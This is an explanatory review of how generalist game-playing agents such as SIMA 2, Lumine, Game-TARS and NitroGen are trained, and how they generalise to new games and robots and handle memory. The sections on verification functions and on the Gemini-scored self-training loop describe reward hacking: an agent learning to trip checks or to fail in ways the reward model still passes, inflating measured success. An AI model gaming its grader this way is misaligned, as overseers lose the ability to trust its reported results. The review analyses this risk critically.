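Choi and colleagues can use videos without a gamepad picture. They trained an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the screen before and after an action and works out what the action was. If the whole view swings to the left, for instance, the player probably moved the mouse left. This is easier than choosing an action, because the effect is already visible. The model minimises the loss

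L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₊τ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where o stands for the screen images and τ is how far into the future the model can look. Without any future images (τ = 0), the correlation between its estimates of horizontal mouse movement and the real movements was only 0.11, and it got 39 per cent of key presses right. With 100 milliseconds of future images, these rose to 0.80 and 73 per cent. Training the model cost about $800. The developers then used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video from 20 games.

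The labels are less reliable for games that the inverse dynamics model has not seen. The text of *D2E* reports a keyboard accuracy of 63 per cent for Battlefield 6, matching or slightly beating a specialised model trained on that game. But its results table shows 48 per cent with no examples from the game, 53 per cent with a short sample and 59 per cent after further training, against 62 per cent for the specialised model. In a second unfamiliar game, the general model got 28 per cent right and the specialised one 12 per cent. The short sample helped most with mouse sensitivity. In Battlefield 6, it reduced the error in the model's mouse movements from a factor of more than three to about 7 per cent.

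When Choi and colleagues used the data to prepare a model for robot tasks, the YouTube labels improved its navigation but lowered its score at handling objects in one simulator from 96.6 to 92.2 per cent. Rough labels may be accurate enough for learning to navigate but not for learning to grip objects.

An inverse dynamics model has some knowledge of what actions do. In the notation used earlier for the transition function T, and with π standing for the players' habits,

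P(a | s, s′) = T(s, a, s′) π(a | s) ÷ Σ_b T(s, b, s′) π(b | s)

where b runs over all the actions the player could have taken. The model only needs enough of T to tell one action from another. To recognise that a player held W, it can notice that the scenery is getting closer, and it doesn't have to predict what lies beyond the next hill. It could therefore be excellent at its job without being a world model.

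Developers can also train an inverse dynamics model by accident. *Game-TARS* reports that its recording software logged actions slightly late, which paired them with images that already showed their effects. A network trained on such data learns to infer each action from its result, but during play it must choose the action before the result exists. The developers corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen and matching its path to the recorded mouse movements.

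### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After cloning, SIMA 2 practises in its training environments. Each practice task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a verification function, a program that decides whether the agent succeeded. Contractors started from random points in the games, explored, and suggested tasks a player could do from there. The SIMA Team found more tasks by running its verification functions over the human recordings and pairing each moment of success with a nearby game state. The team dropped tasks that people couldn't finish in the time allowed. The agent also earns rewards for correctly answering questions about screenshots.

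In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters in the direction

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

R is the reward for the whole attempt, b is a typical reward, and ∇ log π is the change that would make an action more likely. Training makes all the actions in a better-than-usual attempt more likely and those in a worse one less likely. This closely resembles cloning, except that the actions are the agent's own and the reward determines how strongly, and in which direction, each attempt counts. *SIMA 2* does not specify its algorithm, so the formula gives only the principle. A policy that just repeats its last action does poorly in this stage because its reward depends on the results of its actions.

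The weak point is the verification function. Research simulators provide the positions of objects, but commercial games usually don't, so the SIMA Team's programs read text on the screen, check the colours of pixels or look at the agent's key presses. This limits the tasks to those that leave a visible trace, which an agent can sometimes produce by luck. The team's tests now often require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing the task. *GTAGym* (2026) instead checks tasks built from game missions against the game engine's internal state.

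Other developers follow a similar order. Luo and colleagues describe an agent trained first on about 2,400 hours of gameplay, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards checked by the environment. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to SIMA 2's play, because the SIMA Team compares the agent before and after that stage only on language tests.

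### What the model loses

Those tests measure forgetting, the loss of older abilities as a network learns new ones. The previous section gave the fully trained agent's losses relative to the original Gemini model, and the table compares them with the losses after cloning alone.

| Training so far | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −4.0% | −25.5% | −16.3% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | −8.4% | −15.4% | −19.5% |

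If the original model answered 60 out of 100 science questions correctly, a loss of 19.5 per cent would leave it with about 48. *SIMA 2* calls the reductions in mathematics and science "modest" and claims that a model can become highly competent at acting without losing general intelligence. "Modest" is hard to defend for the drop in science, though it is fair in comparison with some other vision-language-action models, which lost the ability to hold a conversation at all after training only on actions.

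After reinforcement learning, the loss in coding doubled and the loss in science grew, while mathematics partly recovered, although the report states that this stage caused no significant further regression. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The report gives no margins of error, and the mathematics questions come from a competition with only 15 questions per paper. Having Gemini Pro give SIMA 2 its instructions partly avoids these losses, because the larger model keeps its original training.

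### An agent that trains on its own play

Contractors can't write tasks and verification functions for every new game, so the SIMA Team tried a loop in which Gemini models set the tasks and score the attempts. A task setter proposes something that SIMA 2 can probably do from the current point in the game. SIMA 2 attempts it, and a reward model scores the video from 0 to 100 based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small set.

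The first experiment took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in SIMA 2's training data. It used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, instead of the task setter. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

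In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, with a prompt to focus on skills needed to progress in the game. It could identify the agent's weak skills and assign more practice. The agent learned this way, for example, to use ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games. When a person then instructed the trained agent through the game's sequence of tools and buildings, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

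The third experiment used Genie 3, which generates playable scenes. SIMA 2 practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised in those scenes.

Related models set the tasks, perform them and grade them, so they may share the same errors. If Gemini tends to mistake a well for a rain collector, the agent may walk to the well and the reward model may count this as a success. Training then makes the mistake more common. For example, if an agent truly succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model passes 90 per cent of real successes and 10 per cent of failures, the measured success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. If the agent then learns to fail in ways that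 the reward model passes half the time, the measured rate rises to 58 per cent with no real improvement.

The fixed-list experiment can't rule this out, because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Its scores matched human preferences on a small set of earlier attempts, but they may not match on attempts by an agent that has since been trained to raise those scores. The comparison with experienced players is also less impressive than it sounds, because a person who stops to look around loses points for unnecessary actions, even if they finish the task.

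Building the shelter is much better evidence because ASKA's own rules, not Gemini's assessment, determine whether a player has the materials and has built something. So the loop did teach the agent real skills, though a person was choosing the instructions and the report doesn't give the number of times the team ran this test.

Genie 3 offers no such check, because it generates images and keeps no record of whether the agent has reached the mushroom. The evidence of improvement there therefore rests on Gemini's scores. The gains in natural scenes make it unlikely that the agent had just memorised the city ones, but a habit that earns high scores from Gemini without completing the task could carry over to new scenes as well as a skill could. The SIMA Team already has five people rate each video in some of its ordinary tests. The team could do the same here, with raters who don't know whether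 a video shows the agent before or after practice.

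## What training across many worlds gains

An agent generalises when it succeeds in situations that differ from its training data, and some of these situations are much harder than others. Suppose an agent has learned to chop down trees from recordings of Valheim. Testing it from a saved game that none of the recordings contain leaves the controls, menus and rules unchanged. Asking it to do something in Valheim that none of the recorded players did calls for familiar actions in a new order. Putting it in another survival game can change the menus, the rules and what each key does. Connecting it to a robot arm gives it a different body, and outside a simulator it also has to cope with real physics.

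Results also depend on whether the agent trains on the new setting before the test. SIMA 2 played its new games without training on them, whereas NitroGen first trained on recordings of its new games.

### New starting points and new tasks

*SIMA 2* reports that its agent succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 across its ten training environments and comes close to experienced human players. The tests start from saved games that were not in the training data, but the maps, items and menus are the same. The report describes what was held out as states in one passage and as tasks in another, and doesn't say how far the instructions differ from those in training. The doubling is therefore safest to treat as evidence about new starting points.

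SIMA 2 still struggles in combat and trails people at gathering resources. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, usually requires a player to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then make split-second decisions if the deer bolts. People did much better at combat without the agent's time limits. Under those limits, they lost time to inattention at the start, system lag and fiddly controls. The limits therefore make SIMA 2 look closer to human level than it would if people had more time.

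Game-TARS's developers trained it on a lot of Minecraft, then tested it on more than 800 tasks in Minecraft worlds it hadn't encountered. *Game-TARS* reports success rates of 72 per cent for exploring and handling objects, 55 per cent for menus and crafting, and 66 per cent for fights. The best earlier agents reached 42, 37 and 32 per cent respectively.

Gamer, the agent for Honkai: Star Rail whose training the previous section outlined, offers a cleaner test of new tasks because its developers left two side quests out of training. Luo and colleagues report that after its first stage of training, Gamer reached 34.4 per cent of the milestones in one quest and 47.9 per cent in the other. After reinforcement learning, it reached 80.0 and 83.6 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from training on annotated play, which also took place between the two measurements. The agent had also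 already learned the game's controls, menus and combat.

Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten games. Some games have fixed levels that could have appeared in its training videos, and others generate new levels each time. NitroGen did about equally well on both kinds, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised routes. But with only 15 attempts per game, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

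### New games

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both ASKA and Minecraft, which its developers had kept out of its gameplay training. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an adjacent object. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark, each in 15 randomly generated worlds. SIMA 1 completed two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. A kind of task appears to count as completed even if the agent succeeded in only some of the 15 worlds, so SIMA 2's result doesn't mean that it succeeded in 52 per cent of its attempts.

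Neither game was entirely new to the agent. Gemini had learned about Minecraft from its general training data, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA, first released in June 2024, is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game, but it is a Viking survival game like Valheim, which SIMA 2 trained on.

Experienced gamers who had never played these two games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32 per cent of 25 ASKA tasks and 19 per cent of 16 MineDojo tasks. *SIMA 2* warns against comparing these scores directly with the agent's because people and the agent failed for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while the agent explored badly. The human scores also cover only part of each test. They leave out fast learning, a major human strength, because players learned a game's mechanics and layout within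 two or three tasks and then no longer counted as newcomers.

The team also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. With a person giving instructions, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game. It read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. In photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, it walked to the places people named. The team gives no success rates for these trials, so it is unclear how reliably SIMA 2 can do these things.

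*Lumine* tests its agent in three games other than Genshin Impact. One of them, Wuthering Waves, came out after the knowledge cutoff of the agent's underlying model, so the agent probably drew little on prior knowledge of the game. *Lumine* describes the agent as generally efficient there, though the agent sometimes misread an on-screen F as an E and pressed the wrong key.

Game-TARS played four browser games that it hadn't trained on. It did about as well as human newcomers in most of them and better in two. These are the best scores from at least five runs, with the game paused while the model computed. The best run can hide many failures. For example, an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The human figure is also the best score among at least four players, so both sides benefit from the method, but the comparison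 is weak evidence about typical play. In ViZDoom, Game-TARS beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every map. These are general-purpose models from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

Magne and colleagues measured how much training on earlier games helps a model learn a new one. They trained NitroGen on every game except one, then trained it further on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computation. The earlier training raised task completion by an average of 10 per cent in a game seen from above at an angle, and 25 per cent in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25 per cent gain would raise a completion rate of 40 per cent to 50 per cent.

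With only 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, the gain was 52 per cent in combat (the widely quoted figure), 25 per cent in navigation and 5 per cent in tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics. This makes sense if NitroGen mostly learned skills that many games share, such as dodging and steering. The new role-playing game probably benefited more because action role-playing games make up 35 per cent of NitroGen's training hours.

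Luo and colleagues describe a smaller test, in browser games, of how far such transfer can go. A model learned from rule-based programs that played two or three games, then attempted two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one new game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with 19 and 12 for the best competing methods. No method completed the second task, which could not be reached within the 100 steps allowed per run.

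Developers can also create more worlds for training. *Player-1* (2026) describes an agent that trained by reinforcement learning in 16 synthetic games and improved at other games. According to Luo and colleagues, the agent succeeded at 38.3 per cent of 300 MineDojo tasks, compared with 12.6 per cent for the best alternative tested.

### From games and simulators to robots

Choi and colleagues tested whether training on computer gameplay helps a model control robots. They trained one copy of a one-billion-parameter vision-language model on 259 hours of human gameplay, then trained both that copy and an untouched one on robot tasks. On LIBERO, a set of tests with a simulated robot arm, the gameplay training raised the success rate from 84.8 to 96.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from long tasks, where success rose from 54.2 to 93.6 per cent.

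Other tests gave smaller or more mixed results. The same gameplay left the average score in simulated navigation unchanged at 75.3 per cent. The score rose to 83.3 per cent only when the developers added the automatically labelled YouTube videos. In Meta-World, another simulator, success rose from 8 to 20 per cent on the hardest tasks but fell slightly on the easy ones. Only one test used a physical robot, an arm that had to put a cube in a box. It succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, up from 21, a difference that could easily be chance.

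*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that simulation helps a physical robot. Its simulator contains 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens for training. The researchers trained a robot model, GR00T N1.5, on 140 demonstrations in a real kitchen, with and without simulated data. Adding the simulated data raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 61.8 to 79.8 per cent. A gap that large over 80 attempts per model is unlikely to be due to chance. The results for single tasks are less certain. Two reported figures, 52 and 84 per cent, are impossible with 20 pass-or-fail attempts per task, so the scoring must have differed from the description.

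The simulated training was unusually relevant because it included versions of the same four tasks, and the developers redrew the images to match the real robot's camera positions. This is a practical way to reduce the need for real demonstrations, but it shows little about how a robot would handle tasks that nobody has simulated.

Even within the simulator, training on many tasks helped little with new ones unless the model was trained further. After learning from 300 tasks, the best of four models succeeded 43.0 per cent of the time at single skills such as opening a drawer, 9.6 per cent at multi-step tasks it had trained on, and 4.4 per cent at multi-step tasks it hadn't. Slightly changing the starting angles of the robot's joints reduced a fully trained model's success on familiar multi-step tasks from 40.6 to 27.9 per cent, while rewording the instructions reduced it only to 38.3 per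 cent.

### Variety, volume or the pretrained model

A gain from training across many worlds can come from the variety of worlds, the amount of data, or the pretrained model. Developers can isolate the effect of variety by changing the number of games while keeping the total hours the same, and the effect of data volume by adding hours of the same games. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they can train the same network on the same gameplay twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones.

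The comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 does none of these. SIMA 2 has a different network, an extra training game and a stage of reinforcement learning that SIMA 1 lacked. Much of its knowledge of Minecraft surely comes from Gemini, but Gemini without gameplay training completed almost none of the tasks in the training environments. Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of gameplay by starting from the same pretrained model each time, but they didn't compare training on many games with training for many hours on one.

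*Game-TARS* reports a large gain, but its evidence has the same gap. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the agent's success in Minecraft from 42 to 65 per cent. Adding image descriptions, question answering and records of agents doing other computer tasks raised it to 72 per cent. Other games evidently helped, but another 200 billion tokens of Minecraft might have helped as much or more.

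A comparison in RoboCasa365 also changes variety and volume together. Its developers first trained GR00T N1.5 on different sets of simulated tasks, then on 50 or 500 demonstrations of each of 50 target tasks. Sixteen of the target tasks were multi-step tasks that none of the earlier sets contained. The table gives success rates.

| Earlier simulated training | All targets, 50 demos | New tasks, 50 demos | All targets, 500 demos | New tasks, 500 demos |
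|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 11.2% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| 50 tasks | 34.7% | 23.8% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| 300 tasks | 40.0% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 tasks plus generated demonstrations | 35.9% | 22.7% | 51.1% | 42.1% |

Training on 300 tasks instead of 50 helped most on new tasks with few demonstrations. But each training task came with 100 demonstrations, so the larger set also had six times as much data. Training on 50 tasks with 600 demonstrations each would show how much of the gain came from the variety of tasks.

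The developers came closer to isolating the effect of variety when they changed the number of kitchens. They used a program to generate demonstrations of the same 17 tasks for each set of kitchens. Without further training, the success rate in new kitchens was 29.6 per cent after training in 5 kitchens, 39.6 per cent after 25, and 44.7 per cent after 2,500. The first fivefold increase in kitchens added ten percentage points, and the next hundredfold increase added about five.

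Luo and colleagues tested 120 combinations of data volume, variety of worlds and model size, the broadest attempt to separate their effects. More data improved play in the training games, while more variety improved play in similar new games but helped little in very different ones. Early in training, the models improved in almost all games, apparently because they were learning the interface, such as how the mouse turns the camera. Later gains were confined to the training games and those closely related to them. This pattern is consistent with NitroGen's large gains in combat and small gains in game-specific tasks.

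*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) directly compares the effects of variety and volume in a world model's training data. Its models learned to predict the next frame of simple games, then each trained on 1,000 recorded steps from five new games. With a similar amount of earlier data, models trained on 20 games with two recordings each predicted 34.0 per cent of frames exactly, while those trained on 4 games with many recordings each predicted 29.2 per cent. Using every recording of all 20 games raised the 20-game figure only to 35.3 per cent, so variety mattered more than volume here. Before the extra training, no model predicted more than 3 per cent of frames correctly. The result comes from a single training seed and five games, and the developers had looked at those games while designing the extra training.

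The amount of data matters more when there is very little of it. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports training a game world model on different amounts of unique footage for a fixed number of steps. With less than about 50 hours of footage, the model failed badly. Beyond that, the images stopped improving, but the model kept getting better at showing the effects of the player's actions. A developer who judged the model only by image realism would therefore have stopped collecting data too early.

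### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model improves as it gets more data, computation or parameters. For data it often has the form

L(D) = L₀ + k × D^(−α)

where L is the model's prediction loss, D is the amount of data, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of data would remove. The constants k and α come from fitting the formula to many training runs. If α is 0.1, for example, ten times as much data removes about 21 per cent of the loss above L₀.

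Tim Pearce and colleagues reported in 2024 that behaviour cloning and world modelling on human gameplay both follow power laws of this kind, with constants that depend on the architecture and how images are converted into tokens. These laws help developers decide how large a model to train for a given budget. They are less useful for predicting how well an agent will play, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee better play. In the Game-TARS experiment on repeated actions, for example, the policy that predicted the recordings less accurately won more fights.

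The formula also treats every hour of data as equally useful. The kitchen results suggest that a hundred hours in new places can help more than a hundred in familiar ones, at least until the training set covers most of the variation the agent will meet. Just 15 of NitroGen's 1,000 games account for more than 15,000 of its 40,000 hours, so its data is less varied than the number of games implies. A scaling law for generalist agents would need at least one more variable, for the variety of worlds, and probably another for how closely those worlds resemble the test.

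### When sharing one model hurts

Behaviour cloning across several games teaches a network to average over the habits of their players. If w stands for a training game and πw for what its players do, the best the network can learn is

π(a | h) = Σ_w P(w | h) × πw(a | h)

where P(w | h) is the probability that the history h came from game w. When players of every game would do the same thing, the average is harmless and the extra data helps. When they would do different things, the policy has to work out which game it is in.

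Suppose 90 per cent of the training data comes from a game in which players at a ledge press the space bar to jump half the time. The other 10 per cent comes from a game with no jumping, where players never press it. If ledges are equally common in both games and look the same, the network learns to press the bar at a ledge 45 per cent of the time in either game. If the screen also shows an icon that is 99 times as common in the second game, the probability that the game is the first one falls from 90 to 8 per cent, and the probability of a key press falls from 45 to about 4 per cent.

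Lumine made this kind of mistake in Honkai: Star Rail, where it tried to jump although that game has no jump. It had learned the habit in Genshin Impact, which uses some of the same controls and screen layouts.

Extra data can also hurt when it is lower in quality or less relevant. In the RoboCasa365 table, adding 1,615 hours of generated demonstrations lowered success on new tasks from 32.3 to 22.7 per cent with 50 demonstrations of each task. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute this to the uneven quality of the generated data. That data also covered only single skills and made up about four fifths of the training hours, so it may have made the model worse at multi-step tasks.

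*Game2Player* (2026) shows that the effect of mixing training data can depend on model size. It trained models on recorded play from vision-language models that looked at screenshots and from programs written to play the games. On one benchmark, a nine-billion-parameter model made 28.6 per cent progress with data from both sources, compared with 25.6 and 20.1 per cent with either alone. A four-billion-parameter model did better with the vision-language models' data alone than with the mixture. On another benchmark, both models did best with the programs' data alone.

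The order of training matters too. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained a robot model in stages on progressively longer tasks, its success at single skills fell from 41.5 per cent to 13.9 after the second stage and 10.6 after the fourth, because it was no longer trained on them. Training on everything at once prevents this forgetting but can leave too little training on the target tasks. A model trained on the earlier and target tasks together succeeded at 22.5 per cent of the target tasks, compared with 51.1 per cent when it trained on the target tasks last.

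Game-TARS found, by contrast, that its agent did worse when it trained on different kinds of data in stages than when it trained on all of them together. The findings are compatible, because the robot model had to do well only on its final tasks, while the Game-TARS agent had to keep everything it had learned.

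## What the agent retains when the view changes

Most vision-language-action models choose each action from a single image or less than a second of video, as Yin, Xu and colleagues point out in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026). Training in more worlds doesn't lengthen that input, so an agent that has walked past a shop still needs some way to remember where the shop is once it is off the screen.

### What a short window leaves out

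Suppose a policy reads only the last k images. If o₁ to oₜ are all the images in the history h, then

π(a | h, g) = π(a | oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ, g)

A policy that sees only the last k images gives each action the same probability after any two histories that end in the same k images. Suppose the right move is "left" after one history and "right" after the other. A policy that goes left with probability p succeeds with probability p in the first case and at most 1 − p in the second, so if the cases are equally common, it averages 50 per cent at best. If there are n equally common histories and each requires a different move, the maximum is 1/n. A larger network or more training data can't raise this limit, because the input doesn't show which history occurred.

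Robots face this limit in practice. In *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a person hid an object in one of four drawers, and a strong robot policy without memory opened the correct drawer 25 per cent of the time. When the policy had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee, it was right half the time.

The argument holds only if the images match exactly. If the person leaves the drawer slightly open, one image is enough. An agent can sometimes leave such a trace for itself, for example by not closing a door behind it.

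Suppose an agent, like Lumine, receives five images a second and keeps the latest 20, which cover four seconds of play. At a fork in the road, it sees a smithy down the left-hand path for one second before mist covers both paths. It spends the next minute in a cave, breaks its sword, and returns to the fork. About 300 images have arrived since it saw the smithy, and it has kept only the last 20. Those 20 would look the same if the smithy were on the right, so the agent can only guess which path leads there.

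Keeping all 300 images would take about 360,000 tokens, at Lumine's 1,200 tokens per image. Keeping one image every three seconds would let the same 20 images cover about a minute, but would capture a one-second glimpse only a third of the time. The agent would then choose correctly at most 67 per cent of the time (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2). It would also lose the fine timing it needs in a fight.

An agent can get around the limit by writing a short note. If it writes "smithy down the left-hand path" and the note stays in its context, it can use those few tokens to pick the right path a minute or an hour later. But the note leaves out how far away the smithy was, what it looked like and whether a cart stood outside, so it won't help if the player later asks for the cart. It also leaves out which way the agent was facing, so "left" will be wrong if the agent comes back from the other side of the fork.

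### Five places to keep information

| Place | What it keeps | What it loses | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past images in the context window | All the detail in the sampled images | Anything before the window or between samples | Grows with the number of images, unless the system reuses earlier computation |
| The agent's written reasoning | Facts the model chose to write down | Everything else, including most spatial detail | A few milliseconds per token in a fast system |
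| A recurrent hidden state | A fixed-size set of numbers | Whatever later updates overwrite | The same at every step, however long the episode |
| A running text summary | The main events, sometimes over many minutes | Appearances, exact positions, often failed attempts | Small if a slower model writes it while the agent acts |
| An external store | Saved images, or lists of objects and events | Whatever the system didn't save or doesn't retrieve | A search before the decision |

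A recurrent network computes its new memory from the old one and the latest observation:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent reads one observation at a time, but an event can affect its memory, m, indefinitely. A running summary works the same way, except that m is text that people can read.

Yin and colleagues argue that retrieval, compression, recurrent states and symbolic stores (such as lists of objects) share a weakness they call write-time commitment. As with the note about the smithy, the system has to select what will remain available before anyone knows what a later decision will need.

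### Lumine's notes and SIMA 2's summaries

Lumine's context holds up to 20 recent images with their actions, plus its latest written thought. When the agent writes a new thought, it discards the old one, clears the images and starts collecting them again. The images cover at most four seconds of video, and just after a thought there are almost none. The caching method that keeps Lumine fast makes it worse at long tasks, and clearing the images largely fixes this.

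The agent retains a fact only if it copies it from each thought into the next. Lumine wrote 593 thoughts during a 56-minute mission, or about one every 5.7 seconds, so keeping a fact for a minute takes about ten copies. If each copy had a 95 per cent chance of including the fact, the fact would last the minute about 60 per cent of the time.

*Lumine* compares versions of the agent on the five parts of this mission, with three attempts at each part:

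| | One image | Up to 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Written reasoning | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Both kinds of memory seem to help, but less of the gain comes from remembering than the table suggests. The versions that reason had 15 extra hours of annotated training data from this mission, and their thoughts also set goals. The extra images partly make up for delay. A version with one image receives the screen as it was before its last mouse movement took effect, so it acts as if the cursor hasn't moved and moves it again. Access to its recent actions prevents this, but that has little to do with remembering a place.

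On Lumine's benchmark of mostly short tasks, success peaked with a history of 10 images and fell with longer ones. *Lumine* suggests that the training data may be the cause, because removing idle moments had cut most of the recordings into pieces shorter than 20 images. The agent also made more control errors with a history than without one.

Lumine's lack of long-term memory shows in longer missions. When a wall stood between Lumine and a quest marker, the agent would start a detour, forget that the direct route was blocked, and turn back towards the marker. With three markers on the screen, it wandered back and forth between them. It usually recovered eventually.

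Written memory can also be wrong. In one mission, Lumine accidentally switched off the game's quest tracking, tried to switch it back on, and wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. It then closed the menu and explored aimlessly for about two hours. Such a mistake can persist when each note builds on the last, though an old image of the menu might have exposed it.

SIMA 2's short memory matters less when Gemini Pro gives the instructions. *SIMA 2* explains that the summary Gemini Pro passes to its own next call can preserve information beyond the context window. But SIMA 2 receives that information only through instructions. If Gemini Pro records that the smithy is on the left, for example, SIMA 2 will go there only if an instruction includes that fact.

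### Summarise the past or keep the video?

Torne and colleagues built a similar two-level memory for robots. A high-level policy reads the current scene, the task and a text summary, then writes an updated summary and the next subtask, such as picking up a bowl. A low-level policy reads the subtask and recent video and moves the arms. This lets the robot carry out tasks that require up to 15 minutes of memory, such as cleaning a kitchen.

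The summary deliberately leaves out detail. To make training examples, the developers asked a language model to keep only what would still matter, so a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl become "three bowls". The summary would then lack the colors if someone later wanted the yellow one. But keeping a full list of past subtasks worked considerably worse. People demonstrating a task usually pick up a bowl once, whereas a robot may fail three times, and the list then contains a run of repeated attempts unlike anything in training. The summary avoids this problem because it doesn't change until the robot has the bowl.

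The video memory keeps a record of failed attempts for the few seconds it is useful. After further training on human corrections, the robot learned to change its grip height when it failed to pick up a chopstick, and to try opening a fridge from the other side when its first attempt failed. A version without memory was trained on the same corrections but had no record of what it had just tried.

Video normally slows a model down because every patch of every image can draw on every other, which takes about n²K² comparisons for K images of n patches each. Torne and colleagues let each patch draw only on others in the same image and on the same patch at other times, which takes about Kn² + nK². For 10 images of 1,000 patches, that reduces 100 million comparisons to about 10 million. The encoder then passes on only its representation of the current image, which includes some information from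 earlier images, so the language model processes no more tokens than it would for a single image. With this method, they used as much as 54 seconds of video.

Yin and colleagues use no summary. Their policy, SimpleMemVLA, reads sparsely sampled video with timestamps, in the format its underlying model learned in pretraining. A minute of video uses 5,600 tokens, fewer than five of Lumine's screenshots use, and the context window could hold roughly 45 minutes. Fitting this much video may be harder in games, where images need enough resolution to keep small text legible. The policy processes most of the video while the robot is still carrying out its previous actions, which cuts the delay per decision from 1.02 to 0.68 seconds. The remaining delay is acceptable for a robot that acts in chunks, but it is more than three times the interval at which Lumine receives images.

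Yin and colleagues tested SimpleMemVLA on RoboMME, a benchmark that *Mem4Act* (2026) describes as 16 tasks covering memory for time, places, objects and procedures. SimpleMemVLA succeeded 88.3 per cent of the time. The best of three alternatives, which used retrieval, compression or a recurrent state with the same underlying model and training, succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues blame write-time commitment, which means deciding in advance what to record. But they also report that a symbolic store with the same limitation reached 84.1 per cent when it received perfect information about the scene. Committing early evidently does little harm when the designers know what kinds of facts the tasks will require, but it could do much more in an open-ended game.

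The ranking may not hold on other tests either. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) reports that a recurrent design averaged 94.5 per cent on four memory tasks, three lasting about 300 frames and one more than 600. In two tests on a physical robot, where the evidence it needed disappeared before it acted, SimpleMemVLA succeeded 58.3 and 70.0 per cent of the time. *ActMem* (2026), which also passes on the internal activity behind an inferred subtask, reports 68.8 per cent on its own real-world memory tasks, ten percentage points above the best competing system with memory.

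Some facts never appear in the camera images. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026) describes a policy that remembers the forces on the robot's hand as well as what the camera saw. In one task, competing policies with visual memory succeeded 55 per cent of the time and those that sensed force never did. In another, the force-sensing policies succeeded 40 to 50 per cent of the time and those with visual memory 15 to 30 per cent. To open a safe, the robot had to remember which key came next and feel whether each press was complete. The policy with both kinds of memory succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts, and the best competitor in 26.7 per cent.

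A benchmark can measure memory only if it keeps the information a policy needs out of view for long enough. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) introduced 90 robot tasks, 80 of which hide a cue that the robot needs later. In 28 of them, the cue is out of sight for longer than 16 frames, the widest fixed window among the models its developers surveyed. On 14 of the tasks, a policy without memory succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time. It did worse on the long ones, but this isn't clear evidence that longer gaps are harder, because the policy also carried out each chunk of actions without using new observations.

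### Maps that nobody asked for

Developers designed all of these memories to help with recall, but an older experiment shows that a memory can come to resemble a map without any such design. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement and knew where the goal lay relative to the start. Their recurrent network had no mapping component, and training rewarded them for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

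The agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time in houses they had never visited, mostly by following walls. Without memory, they almost never reached it. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

Wijmans and colleagues then took an agent that had reached its goal, copied its memory (its hidden state) into a second blind agent, and gave that agent the same trip from the start. The second agent cut out the first one's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never touched. It scored 85.0 for path efficiency, where 100 means always taking the shortest route, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. A second agent that began with a blank memory scored 13 points lower than one with the copied memory. That difference is a safer measure of what the memory contributed than the 22-point gap between the first and second agents.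 The memory helped equally on the return trip, so it wasn't just a list of moves to repeat.

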